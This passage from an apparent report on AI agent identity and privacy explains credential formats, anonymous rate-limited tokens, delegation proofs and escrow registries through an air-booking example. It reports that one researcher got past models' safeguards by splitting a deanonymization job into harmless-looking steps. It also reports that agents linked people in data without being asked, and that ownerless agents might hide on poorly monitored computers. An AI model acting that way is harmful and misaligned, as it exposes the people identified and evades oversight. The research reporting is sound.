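- In device retrieval, the phone passes signed data directly to the reader, and neither has to be online.
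- In server retrieval, the reader sends the issuing authority a token that identifies the holder, and the authority returns the data in real time.

The standard requires device retrieval and also allows server retrieval. AAMVA prohibited server retrieval in 2025, and its July 2026 guidelines keep the ban, according to Engadget's *The safety and privacy concerns of storing your driver's license*.

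The ACLU wrote that digital licences "are being built" to notify the government every time somebody uses one. That seems too strong for an optional feature. Manu Sporny, a software executive who supports the campaign, even cited the claim that nobody had implemented the feature as a reason to delete it. The campaign makes a better argument in its statement, quoted by StateScoop, that if a system has this capability, "even inactively, it will eventually be used". An industry group's reply, *Statement from the Identity & Access Forum Steering Committee on mDL Privacy* (2025), says that people had misrepresented the standard but doesn't specify which claims were wrong.

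Looker (2025), a developer of identity standards, supported the campaign's aim but objected, in an exchange with Sporny, that an issuer can't turn on server retrieval unless the holder's phone and the verifier's reader both support it. This is less of an obstacle where the same government chooses the suppliers of both. Sporny worried that suppliers who build the feature will win the contracts.

Looker also noted that other formats can leak information. An issuer of W3C verifiable credentials could put a web address unique to one person in her credential. A verifier that looked up the address during a check would reveal where she was using the credential. The W3C format was one of the better options for Mara's delegation chain, so a company that adopts it should make sure its software doesn't fetch such addresses.

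Supporters of the campaign disagree about what counts as phoning home. *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"*, from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), includes any direct contact between verifier and issuer, even a check for revocation. Sporny, whom Blockchain Commons quotes, thinks that downloading a status list reveals far less than asking the issuer about one person at one shop. He is right if the list is long. When the airline downloads a list of a million credentials, the issuer learns only that at least one of a million people may be dealing with the airline. A list of ten would reveal almost as much as a direct question.

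### How few details identify someone

Removing Mara's name from the records may not hide her. Imagine anonymised records of a million people who each took one trip last year. One in 365 travelled on a given date and one in 2,000 on a given route. If date and route are independent, the average number of people who match both is

1,000,000 × 1/365 × 1/2,000 ≈ 1.4.

Neither detail reveals much alone, but together they reduce a million candidates to about 1.4. Someone who is looking for Mara knows that she matches, and the probability that nobody else does is about e^(−1.37), or 25%. If the records also show the hour of each request, and requests are spread evenly over 24 hours, that probability rises to about 94%.

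Real trips aren't independent in this way. Many people take a popular route just before Christmas, while a trip on a rare route in February may be unique even without the hour. Linking a unique record to a name requires outside information, which can come from a colleague who knows that Mara went to Oslo that day or from another database that contains the same trip.

Researchers have known for years that a few details can identify most people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites a study in which four times and locations were enough to identify 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Identifying people this way used to require well-structured data or a skilled investigator. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents had removed that requirement.

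Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and an agent with web search then tried to identify the user. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per profile. People who link to their own LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

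Three papers studied interviews about how scientists use AI in their work, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available AI tools to connect six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee. She got past the models' safeguards by breaking the job into harmless-looking steps. Lermen and colleagues didn't need to break up the job, and their agent identified nine of 33 scientists, according to their own manual check.

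In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could identify people from several kinds of trace. In one test, agents received a few of a person's film ratings, with errors added to the stars and dates, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users. Other tests used old AOL search histories, chosen for their distinctive clues, and ChatGPT conversations with names and email addresses masked. Their agent also identified six of the scientists in the Anthropic interviews, though the researchers couldn't tell whether these were the same six that Li had found.

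| Experiment | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 forum profiles | 226 correct, 25 wrong |
| Li | 24 interviews | 6 linked to specific works |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews | 9 identified, 2 apparently wrong |
| Ko and colleagues | Two film ratings, 1,000 possible users | 79% found by GPT-5, 53% by Claude 4.5, 56–60% by an older hand-built method |
| Ko and colleagues | Anthropic's interviews with scientists | 6 identified |
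| Ko and colleagues | 40 selected search histories | 10 identified |
| Ko and colleagues | 30 ChatGPT conversations | 1 person identified |

The experiments show that agents can re-identify people cheaply, but not how often an attack on ordinary records would succeed. Most of the samples were small or favoured easy cases. The ChatGPT conversations came from a group of at most twelve people, which let the researchers confirm the one match. Most of the other conversations supported only a broad guess. None of the experiments used records of delegation between agents. Those records would probably be most like the film ratings, because they contain dates and structured fields, but they would have no artificial errors.

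Ko and colleagues also found that agents sometimes link people when nobody has asked them to. They built pairs of ten-row tables, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both, and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 46 of 60 cases and GPT-5 in eight. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's average rate of linking from 77% to 7%, while its success at the analysis fell only from 97% to 92%. When the request named a target, the same instruction cut Claude's success at the assigned task from 99% to 45%. An airline that asks an agent to study its booking logs could therefore identify customers without intending to, although real logs are far larger than these tables.

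### From records to surveillance

The surveillance argument has four premises: checks leave records, agents will handle much of a person's life, the records can be joined, and someone will have the means and the motive to join them. If all four are true, companies that set out to verify purchases will also have built a way to watch the people who make them.

Checking a credential doesn't have to leave a record with its issuer. Biometric Update's *US states deepen mobile ID rollouts* reports that, according to the state of Illinois, neither the state nor Apple knows when or where somebody presents an Illinois licence stored in Apple Wallet. Some interactions don't need an identity check at all. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?*, adapted from an August 2026 talk by the company's founder, Wayne Chang, gives the example of an agent that researches a topic on public websites. But a company that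 accepts a credential usually keeps some record. The airline needs a record of Mara's purchase to give her a refund, and her wallet can't control what the airline does with that record.

The idea that agents will handle much of a person's life is a forecast, and people may prefer to do sensitive things themselves. SpruceID reports that the number of people eligible for digital credentials held in wallets has grown from about 65 million in 2021 to over 840 million, but those people don't necessarily use the credentials or give them to agents. However, the argument doesn't depend on agents handling most of life. Flanagan lists tasks that people might want help with, such as managing a medical condition, finding affordable housing or using websites with a disability. A few of these could reveal more about a person than years of grocery orders.

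A related objection is that advertisers and data brokers already track people across the web. Flanagan accepts this but thinks agents could make much more information available. Signatures would also make the information more reliable. A signed mandate states what a person wanted and is hard for her to disown, whereas a browsing history only suggests what she wanted and may have been produced by someone else in her household.

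Records are harder to join when different companies hold them under different identifiers and in different formats, but Chang describes two arrangements in which this protection fails. If one platform runs everything, it already has a central ledger of the user, her agents, their actions and the companies they dealt with, so it doesn't need to join any records. If companies attach the user's identity to every interaction, each of them can observe her, creating what Chang calls a "distributed tracking mesh".

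Chang prefers a wallet from which an agent presents only the proof each company needs. SpruceID sells identity systems to governments, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but his description of the other two designs seems accurate. The mesh is somewhat safer than the ledger because it does not require companies to pool their records, where one thief could steal them all.

Interoperability would weaken the protection Mara gets from scattered records. For the broker's and the airline's logs to be useful in a dispute, both have to identify her request in the same way. A shared request number does this, but it also lets anyone with both logs match the entries exactly, without the guesswork used in the experiments. Companies could limit this by using a new number for each request and keeping any link between requests out of the logs.

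The objection to the last premise is that companies guard their customer data from competitors and that laws can forbid tracking. Some people who work on the driving licence standard take this view and regard the trustworthiness of issuers as a matter for law, according to Biometric Update's *ISO's mDL standard can't guarantee issuer trustworthiness*. Since May 2026, a Utah law has barred the state from building any mechanism to track where people present their digital credentials. It also imposes duties on every organisation that accepts one. There is little evidence yet of how the law works at scale, according to Biometric Update's *Utah pushes SEDI privacy framework as alternative to digital ID tracking*.

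DIF replies that policies change while designs persist, and that officials "cannot press a button they do not have". This argument is persuasive for live checks, which designers can often leave out. It is less helpful for the airline's sales records, which have to exist, so Mara depends on the law and on how soon the airline deletes them.

Companies and governments both have motives to use verification for surveillance. An airline with access to Mara's past mandates could learn how much she is usually willing to pay and charge her accordingly, which Utah's chief privacy officer, Christopher Bramwell, calls surveillance pricing. A government might want to know who is travelling to a protest. The ACLU adds that if a system contacts the issuer every time a credential is used, a government could also block a person's credential. Being blocked would be worse than being watched for someone who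 relies on an agent to buy medicine or claim benefits.

Surveillance is becoming cheaper. A search like the one Lermen and colleagues ran costs $1 to $4 per profile, so searching a million profiles would cost $1 million to $4 million, which a government or a large company could afford. If the error rate were the same as in their Hacker News test, the search would also name the wrong person about 74,000 times, harming people who weren't in the records at all.

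Records can be stolen even when no law or contract gives access to them. Biometric Update's *US mobile driver's license rollouts lag as reader authentication advances* reports that Colorado was preparing in late 2026 to notify about 100,000 people after a breach of its state app. The breach did not involve agents, but a log of what people's agents had done for them would be at least as attractive to a thief.

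Certification could expose still more. An agent's behaviour depends on its memory and instructions as well as its model, so a body checking whether Mara's assistant is safe might ask to see all three. It would then have her health questions and travel plans. People in authoritarian countries could not count on a court or regulator to restrain such a body.

One way to avoid this is to require IDs only from agents that act for companies and governments, and to disclose a private user's identity only on a court order. That might work fairly well for Mara's booking. The brokerage's agent would identify itself to the airline, and the brokerage would be responsible for fraud, while Mara's assistant wouldn't need a public ID. But the airline would still have to confirm that someone had agreed to pay the €525.

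## Proving authority without revealing the principal

The airline can confirm that somebody has agreed to pay without learning who. The cryptographer David Chaum made the general case for this in *Security Without Identification* (1985), where he warned of a "dossier society" in which computers infer people's habits, whereabouts and associations from records of their transactions. He claimed that designers could avoid this and still keep large transaction systems secure for both individuals and organisations. Chaum expected people to handle their payments with a personal "card computer", a job Mara's phone could do today.

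Mara and the airline want several different things from such a system, and a technique may provide some without the others:

- hiding the principal, so that the airline doesn't learn it is dealing with Mara;
- unlinkability between relying parties, so that two airlines comparing records can't tell they served the same person;
- unlinkability from the issuer, so that her identity service can't tell where she used its credential, even if an airline hands over everything it received;
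- protection against overuse, so that nobody can use a permission more often than its terms allow.

Protection against overuse is hard to combine with the rest, because the obvious way to count a customer's requests is to recognise the customer.

### A different identifier for every airline

A pairwise pseudonym is an identifier that is stable towards one relying party and different towards every other. Mara's phone can make them with HMAC, the keyed function that macaroons use. It keeps one secret key *K* and computes

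*P*₁ = HMAC(*K*, "airline-one.example"), for example 9f2c41…

*P*₂ = HMAC(*K*, "airline-two.example"), for example 07be93…

The first airline sees 9f2c41… whenever Mara's assistant returns, so it can remember her seat preference or block her after a fraud. The second airline sees 07be93…, and nobody without *K* can tell that the two strings refer to the same person.

The identity service could hold *K* instead, but then it could compute all of Mara's pseudonyms and recognise her in any airline's logs. If her phone holds *K*, Mara could pose as a thousand customers, as she could with any self-issued identifier.

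Palakodety sketches a partial solution in which Mara's phone creates a batch of identifiers and combines them in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes whose top value, the root, depends on everything below it. She registers only the root with a coordinator, who publishes lists of valid and withdrawn roots. When she presents an identifier, her phone adds a zero-knowledge proof that it belongs to a tree with a valid root. The coordinator never sees the identifiers, and the airline never learns which root is hers. This keeps out invented identifiers but doesn't prevent overuse, because Mara can put a thousand identifiers in one tree and use a new one at every visit.

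The airline that sells Mara the ticket has to record her name anyway, so a pseudonym would help mainly with the eleven airlines that only quote a fare.

### Disclosing part of a credential

Selective disclosure means proving some facts in a credential while withholding the rest. SD-JWT, an IETF format, does this with salted hashes.

1. The identity service lists facts about Mara, such as her name, her date of birth and whether she has a valid means of payment. It adds a random string, called a salt, to each fact and hashes the two together.
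2. It signs the list of hashes and sends it to her phone, along with the facts and salts.
3. The phone gives an airline the signed list, but only the facts and salts that the airline needs.
4. The airline hashes what it received, finds the results in the list and verifies the signature.

Without salts, the airline could hash all 36,525 dates in a century and see which one matched her date of birth.

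The airline learns only the facts that Mara discloses, but the signature and hashes stay the same, so two airlines can match them, as with any reused grant. The identity service can match them too. It could stop the airlines from doing so by issuing a batch of single-use copies with different salts, but it would still recognise every copy because it made them all.

BBS signatures avoid this. For each use, the phone computes a fresh zero-knowledge proof that it holds the issuer's signature on a set of facts that includes the disclosed ones, and it sends this proof instead of the signature. Two such proofs have nothing in common except the disclosed facts and the issuer, so even the issuer can't match them. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify each proof.

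The drawback is that BBS relies on pairings, a special operation on elliptic curves. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, note that less software and hardware supports pairings than ordinary elliptic curves. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, write that BBS+, a close variant, has no obvious path to a quantum-resistant version.

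Proofs of this kind can also hide Mara's price ceiling, which the airline has so far had to see in order to check it. Suppose her grant contains a commitment in place of the figure:

*C* = 600·*G* + *r*·*H*,

where *G* and *H* are public points on an elliptic curve and *r* is a random number that hides the 600. The airline subtracts its price:

*C* − 525·*G* = 75·*G* + *r*·*H*.

The broker's agent then proves that the result contains a number from 0 to 1,023. It commits to ten binary digits and shows that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the hidden number (here 64 + 8 + 2 + 1). The airline learns only that the ceiling is at least €525. A price of €615 would leave −15, which, in this arithmetic, becomes a number far too large for ten binary digits.

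The proof hides the ceiling from the airline but not from the broker's agent, which needs it to make the proof. The airline could still discover the ceiling by raising its price in small steps until the proofs stopped. The agent should therefore make a proof only for a fare it has decided to buy.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) generalises the idea to a proof that the agent, the request, its context and the applicable policy are consistent with each other, while keeping some attributes private. The paper's evidence is a prototype, which suggests that such a system is feasible but doesn't show how well it would work between real companies.

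### A hundred searches and no more

A BBS credential for fare searches would let its holder search without limit. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that websites need a limit for each user, because otherwise they often have to block a whole agent platform to stop one user's attack. Web Bot Auth identifies only the platform, and Cloudflare doesn't want to extend it to individual users because of the risk to their privacy.

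Suppose each airline allows Mara 100 fare searches a day. Privacy Pass, an IETF protocol, can enforce this limit with blind signatures, in which the issuer signs a number it can't see. The following example uses RSA, a common signature method, with a tiny key. The public key is the pair 55 and 3, and the private key is 27.

1. Mara's phone picks a token number, 8, and a blinding number, 2. It computes 8 × 2³ = 64, takes the remainder after dividing by 55, and sends the result, 9, to the issuer.
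2. The issuer confirms that Mara may have a token. It raises 9 to the power of 27, takes the remainder after dividing by 55, and returns the result, 4.
3. The phone divides 4 by the blinding number and gets 2, which is a valid signature on 8.
4. Her agent later gives an airline the pair (8, 2). The airline checks that 2³ = 8 and that it hasn't seen token 8 before.

The issuer saw 9 and 4, while the airline saw 8 and 2. The issuer can't work out which session produced the token, because for each session there is a blinding number that would connect it to the token. Real keys have more than 600 digits.

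If the issuer gives Mara 100 tokens, her agent can run only 100 searches. But issuing more takes little traffic. With a standard key, Cloudflare puts it at 512 bytes per token, or about 51 kilobytes for 100. Mara also can't safely use the same token at two airlines, because they could match its number, so 100 searches at each of twelve airlines would take 1,200 tokens.

The Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), which Yun and colleagues specify, replaces all of these with one credential.

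1. Mara's phone generates a secret number *s* and obtains a credential for it without revealing *s* to the issuer.
2. The phone and the airline each convert a public text, such as the airline's name and today's date, into the same point *T* on an elliptic curve.
3. For each search, her agent takes the next unused number *n* from 0 to 99 and computes a tag, *t* = (*s* + *n*)⁻¹·*T*.
4. It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid credential, that it computed the tag correctly, and that *n* is between 0 and 99. It reveals neither *s* nor *n*.
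5. The airline verifies the proof and looks for the tag among those it has already received that day. If the tag is new, the airline records it and answers the search.

The agent can't use *n* = 100 for a 101st search because it can't produce the proof. The proof expresses *n* as a sum of hidden parts, each either included or left out. The parts are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 36, which can make every number up to 99 and nothing higher. If the agent reuses a number, such as 7, it produces the same tag again, and the airline refuses the request. The airline then knows that the two requests with that tag came from the same credential, but not whose credential it was or which other requests came from it.

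Another airline has a different *T*, so its tags have no visible relation to the first airline's, and the count restarts from zero. The phone has to keep an accurate count, because if two copies of Mara's agent share a credential without coordinating, both may use *n* = 7, and the airline will refuse a legitimate search.

ARC's other weakness is that verifying a proof requires the issuer's private key. Cloudflare says that a credential it issues would therefore work only at websites that use Cloudflare. This fits poorly with the open ecosystem of anonymous credentials that Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) called for. Rescorla and Barnes avoid the problem by having each website, or the company that hosts it, issue its own ARC credentials. An agent first registers with an attester, an organisation that checks whether the agent meets its published policy. The agent then proves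 to each website in zero knowledge that some attester approved it. The proof includes a value that stays the same if the agent applies to the same website again during the same period, so the agent can't collect a second credential. This proof takes a lot of computation, but the agent needs it only once per website in each period.

The IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026. According to the public history of a companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group had found no attractive version whose unlinkability would survive quantum computers. The tag formula would let a large enough quantum computer recover *s* + *n* from any tag. The numbers from two of Mara's tags would be at most 99 apart, whereas two strangers' numbers would almost never be that close. An airline that kept its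 tags could therefore link her searches years later, and two airlines could link her across their records. The group plans to work on alternatives. Rescorla and Barnes built their April draft on ARC, so that draft would need a replacement for ARC too.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), a related design, keep a hidden balance inside the credential. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) specifies how clients would obtain and spend them. At each request, the agent proves that its balance is high enough, and the website returns a new credential with a lower balance. The website can deduct more for a suspicious request, or end access by returning nothing. But the agent must wait for each new credential before making its next request, which is inconvenient for software that normally sends many requests at once.

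### Hiding a delegation chain

The broker makes verification harder because the airline has to check a chain of grants, not just one credential. Delegatable anonymous credentials let an agent prove that the chain is valid without revealing who is in it.

Suppose the airline trusts the key *k*₀ of Mara's identity service. The service signs Mara's key *k*₁, Mara signs her assistant's key *k*₂, and the assistant signs the key *k*₃ of the broker's agent. In the ordinary check, the airline sees all of these keys. In the anonymous version, it receives a zero-knowledge proof of the following statement: there are keys *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃ and signatures *σ*₁, *σ*₂, *σ*₃ such that

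Verify(*k*₀, *k*₁, *σ*₁), Verify(*k*₁, *k*₂, *σ*₂) and Verify(*k*₂, *k*₃, *σ*₃)

all return yes, and the sender holds the private key for *k*₃. The airline learns that a chain of three signatures begins with an identity service it trusts, but not who is in the chain.

If the broker's agent had to build this proof from the raw keys and signatures, it would still learn Mara's key. In 2009 Mira Belenkiy and colleagues solved this with proofs that a recipient can randomise. The assistant can pass on a proof about Mara's key instead of the key itself. The broker's agent can then add its own link and change the random parts of the proof, so nobody can match the new version to the old one.

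Each handover makes such a proof longer. *PCC* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier schemes and finds that the holder still learns the chain's length in all of them. In the paper's example, a manager who arranges loans can then learn that there are several intermediaries between him and the lender, and bypass them to keep more of the fees.

The Proof-Carrying Credentials design replaces the chain with a single proof. At each handover, the software verifies the proof it received and checks that the new grant stays within the old one, which is the attenuation rule. It then produces a new proof that it did both correctly. The airline verifies only the newest proof, which covers every earlier step. But it can no longer count the links, so it can't check for itself that Mara's permission changed hands only once. A designer would have to put that limit inside the proof, for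 instance as a hidden number that falls by one at each handover.

### Proving that a human is behind the agent

A limit of 100 searches per credential is useless if Mara can use 50 email addresses to get 50 credentials, because she can then make 5,000 searches. Every anonymous limit therefore depends on something that people can't easily get more of.

World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to check that each person enrols only once. Its AgentKit lets an agent show that it acts for a verified human without naming that person. An airline could also use this to count a thousand forked copies of an agent as one customer.

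The objections concern enrolment more than later use. Mara can replace a stolen password but not her irises, so she has to trust the scanner and its operator. People who refuse a scan, or live far from a scanner, can't take part. The operator also becomes a trust root, and if it enrolled people who don't exist, no airline could tell. A proof of this kind also doesn't show that the human has anything to do with the request. Someone may have sold or lent their enrolment, and even if Mara uses her own, the proof doesn't show that she approved a €525 purchase.

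Device makers can vouch for users instead, as Apple does with Private Access Tokens. In *PACT*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objects that these tokens tie smooth access to the web to expensive hardware and one manufacturer's rules about software. Mozilla proposes letting many organisations vouch for people, based on anything an attacker can't cheaply duplicate, such as a paid subscription or a phone number. The user receives tokens from these organisations and exchanges one for a credential whose hidden balance rises or falls with the user's behaviour. An accompanying proof shows only that an organisation the website trusts issued the token, not which one, because that would reveal where Mara has an account.

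An agent could carry its user's credentials, in which case the user stays accountable for it, or its operator could vouch for it. But because a website can't tell a strong endorsement from a weak one, it has to limit every newcomer to the access that the weakest endorsement justifies. Mozilla also describes PACT as a sketch that still needs rigorous security analysis. For fare searches, PACT seems better suited than an iris scan, since the airline wants to prevent floods of requests and doesn't particularly need proof that the customer is human.

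### What the proofs cost

In October 2025 Cloudflare published measurements of four schemes it had implemented in the same programming language. VOPRF tokens resemble blind-signature tokens, but verifying a VOPRF token requires the issuer's private key.

| Scheme | Data the agent sends per use | Server's time per use | Server's time to issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA token | 300 bytes | 0.04 ms | 2.69 ms per token |
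| VOPRF token | 96 bytes | 0.06 ms | 0.10 ms per token, in batches of 1,000 |
| ARC, limit of 1,000 uses | 288 bytes | 0.74 ms | 1.35 ms per credential |
| ACT, 1,000 credits | 1,867 bytes | 1.79 ms | 0.25 ms per credential |

Cloudflare concludes that issuing and checking single-use tokens currently takes a server less computing time than verifying anonymous credentials. Its own figures support this for VOPRF tokens, which take about 0.16 ms each in total, but not for blind RSA tokens, which take 2.73 ms each.

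The ARC figures are also too low for the version described above, because Cloudflare took its measurements before ARC included the proof that *n* is within the limit. A request now takes 1,260 bytes with a limit of 100 and 1,647 bytes with a limit of 1,000, according to Yun and colleagues' formula. The larger figure is almost six times the measured size. The times must have risen too.

Hiding a whole chain requires more computing resources. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of their design on consumer hardware, with chains of 1 to 16 steps. The conventional version produced proofs of 7.3 kilobytes, which took 35 to 36 ms to verify. The version designed to resist quantum computers produced proofs of 157.9 kilobytes, which took 3.8 ms to verify, and each handover took about a second to compute. These figures did not change with the length of the chain.

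An extra second hardly matters for Mara's one purchase, but fare searches are far more numerous. At 10,000 searches a second, verifying ARC requests at the measured speed would occupy seven to eight processor cores, which a large airline could easily afford. With quantum-resistant chain proofs, the airline would receive about 1.6 gigabytes every second at the same search rate. A sensible design would use rate-limited credentials for searches and save the chain proofs for purchases.

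### How an anonymous request can still identify someone

The timing of a request can reveal the principal even when the proof does not. If the identity service issues Mara a credential at 14:30:01 and an airline receives an anonymous request at 14:30:02, the two companies can guess that the events are linked. Her agent can make this harder by obtaining credentials well in advance.

The request also comes from a network address, and a home network's address may point to a single household. Agents that run in a large data centre share addresses, hardware and software with many others, which helps to hide their users from websites but not from the company that runs the agents.

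The anonymity of Mara's request depends on how many people could have sent it. In the scheme Rescorla and Barnes propose, the possible senders are everyone with a credential from the same attester. If a specialist attester has only five clients, the airline knows that one of those five sent the request. A dishonest website that acts as its own attester could narrow the group further by using a different signing key for each client. Clients can detect this only if they can check that everyone receives the same key.

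The task may also reveal who the principal is, just as a few details can identify someone in anonymised records. A request for wheelchair assistance and room for a cello may fit only one traveller on a given day.

Some parties already know who Mara is, and cryptography can't remove that knowledge. The broker may have her name from an earlier trip, and the airline could identify her by matching the anonymous requests it receives against the broker's log. According to Mozilla, Apple's tokens also depend on keeping two parties separate, because the party that vouches for the device and the party that issues the tokens could together track users. Customers can also cooperate to get around search limits. Mara might lend Jonas her unused searches at one airline and borrow his at another, and each airline would see a customer who stays within the limit.

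Withdrawing an anonymous credential takes more work than withdrawing an ordinary one. An agent that disclosed its credential's position on a status list would reveal an identifier, so it has to prove that its credential isn't among the withdrawn ones without revealing which credential it has. In a chain, the broker's agent has to prove this for credentials whose owners it isn't supposed to know. Acar and Nguyen, in *Revocation for Delegatable Anonymous Credentials*, show that this is possible using an accumulator, a short value that represents the whole list of withdrawn credentials. A credential's owner can pass on the ability to prove that the credential isn't on that list.

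A revocation list helps when Mara withdraws her own permission, but an airline that wants to exclude an abusive customer doesn't know which credential to put on it. Cloudflare suggests giving the agent an extra single-use token after each acceptable request and requiring it for the next, so that the airline can shut the agent out by withholding the token. But then the agent can't send requests to several websites at once, and if it loses access at one website, it loses access at all the others that accept the credential. The airline also has to judge each request on its own, although an attack may become visible only over many requests. ACT handles this problem better because suspicious requests can use up the hidden balance faster.

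Reputation is the hardest thing to reconcile with anonymity, because a record of good conduct has to be attached to a lasting identifier. Rescorla and Barnes accept that their system can't support lists of individually approved or banned agents, audits of an agent's behaviour, or a reputation for each agent. A website can judge only the attester. If one of an attester's eleven clients misbehaves and rate limits don't contain the damage, the website has to tolerate it or block all eleven.

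Pairwise pseudonyms are a reasonable compromise for purchases. The first airline can base its trust in 9f2c41… on ten years of history, but 07be93… is new to the second. Mara therefore loses the benefit of her good record when she changes airlines, and a fraudster escapes a bad one in the same way. A pseudonym also leaves the airline with no name to pursue if a payment is fraudulent.

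## Tracing a harmful action to a responsible person

In identity escrow, a third party can reveal the principal behind a pseudonym under set conditions. For example, an airline can sell to an anonymous customer if a third party keeps the customer's name and will release it after a fraud. Whether escrow is worthwhile depends on how much a victim gains from learning the name and on who else could obtain it.

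### Why a victim may need a name

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways to hold agents accountable: watching what they do, keeping a public record of their conduct, blocking harmful actions in advance, and tracing harm to a person afterwards. The paper argues that the first three are useful but give a victim no legal remedy. Someone can watch everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. A public record of bad conduct warns future customers but doesn't compensate those already harmed, and no preventive check catches every harmful action.

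Legal remedy, on this view, needs a reliable path from a harmful action to a definite legal person, which opens only through due process, such as a court order. The path has two links:

action → agent → person.

A signed purchase request that the airline has kept can supply the first link, and an escrow record can supply the second. A court connects the two.

Victims can sometimes be compensated even if nobody traces the harmful action to a person. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, told a 2026 conference that legal protection against agents' fraudulent purchases currently comes from credit card rules, as Biometric Update reports. If a stranger's agent buys a ticket with Mara's card, she may get her money back even if nobody ever finds the stranger. An identifiable party still has to pay her, but that party is a company she already knows. The law could also make an agent's operator pay for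 certain harms, which would match public expectations. In a survey of 2,026 American adults by the fraud-prevention firm SEON, 65% would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*.

Tracing matters most when no such company has to pay, or when the fraudster will carry on until somebody stops him.

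### When the path leads to the wrong person, or to nobody

Suppose a fraudster pays a student €50 to verify her identity and register his agents as hers. The registration is genuine and every signature is valid, so a trace leads to the student. He et al. call her a straw principal and concede that the person a trace identifies isn't always the one responsible. They expect a black market in verified identities, because earlier real-name schemes produced one. The student may be able to identify the fraudster, but if he recruited her online under a false name, the investigation could end with her.

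Stolen keys cause a different error. If a thief copies the private key of Mara's assistant, the thief's purchases will be traced to Mara. He et al. claim that nobody can frame an innocent person in their system, because an attacker can't forge a registration. But their threat model excludes theft of the principal's own keys, so the claim doesn't cover Mara's case. A trace should therefore start an investigation, in which Mara can show that somebody stole the key, rather than settle who is liable.

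An agent may also have no principal. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that such an agent might run itself on poorly monitored computers to avoid detection. An escrow service would then have no name to release. Registration helps only indirectly, by letting banks and shops refuse unregistered agents. Otherwise, investigators have to find out who developed the agent and who pays for its computers. This can work, since investigators eventually traced the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI even though no general ID system for agents existed.

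Some lawmakers would make the agent's own legal entity the defendant. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill for companies that humans own and agents operate, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. A victim would then have an identifiable legal person to sue, but would gain little if the company had no money. Hadfield and colleagues add that people might use such companies to avoid liability, and they doubt that accountability requires legal personhood.

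### A registry with sealed records

Hadfield and colleagues' own proposal came out of a workshop that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, held in August 2026 with Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. The 25 participants came from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry. The proposed design would work as follows for Mara's assistant.

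1. The assistant registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to Mara and gives it a pseudonymous identifier.
2. It files an "agent profile" with a registry. The profile lists the models it uses, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent. It also names Mara, and states what the agent may do and who approved this.
3. The airline chooses how much to check, depending on what is at stake. It can ignore the agent's identity, confirm that the identifier exists, or query parts of the profile if the agent permits it.
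4. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive records, including the link between the identifier and Mara.
5. If the agent causes harm, this third party discloses some or all of the records in response to legal process.

Companies could start with existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body.

It is unclear whether each airline would see a different identifier. Hadfield and colleagues call the identifiers pairwise, which should mean that they differ, but also compare them to licence plates, which look the same to everybody. Airlines could use a single identifier to match their records. It is also unclear when the airline may learn Mara's name. Hadfield and colleagues let counterparties trace an agent by asking the registry "as necessary" in one passage, but reserve sensitive data for due process in another. If the registry answered every airline that asked, the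 pseudonym would give Mara almost no privacy.

Workshop participants also wanted identifiers to record when agents fork or merge, and to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds or 20 years. The proposal lists these as requirements but doesn't explain how to meet them.

### China's two custodians

China has built a national identity layer for agents in which no single organisation holds the full link between an agent and a person. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency, knows which agent belongs to which reference number. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which is responsible for the police, knows which person the number stands for. This description comes from He and colleagues, who are not independent observers, since several of them work for organisations that help run the system, including SIC.

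If Mara used this system, she would register her assistant in these steps.

1. She opens SIC's application, which redirects her to the ministry's identity service. The service verifies who she is, partly by scanning her face.
2. The service tells SIC that she is a real person and gives it a pairwise reference number, say R81, but not her name.
3. SIC issues her a decentralised identifier.
4. She installs SIC's connector on her own device. Her assistant generates a key pair, and SIC issues a credential that ties the public key to her identifier.
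5. When the assistant calls a service that requires accountability, it sends a fresh proof that a verified person stands behind it. The service keeps the proof and learns nothing about who she is.

To trace the assistant, a legal authority first orders SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, R81, and then orders the MPS to identify the person it belongs to. Because neither agency holds both records, a thief who breaks into one of them can't match agents to names, as he could by breaking into a single registry.

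Mara would repeat only the fourth step for each new agent. That is convenient, but it also lets a fraudster who has recruited one student register a thousand agents in her name. Sub-agents on the same connector share their parent's key, so a signature may identify a group of agents without showing which one acted.

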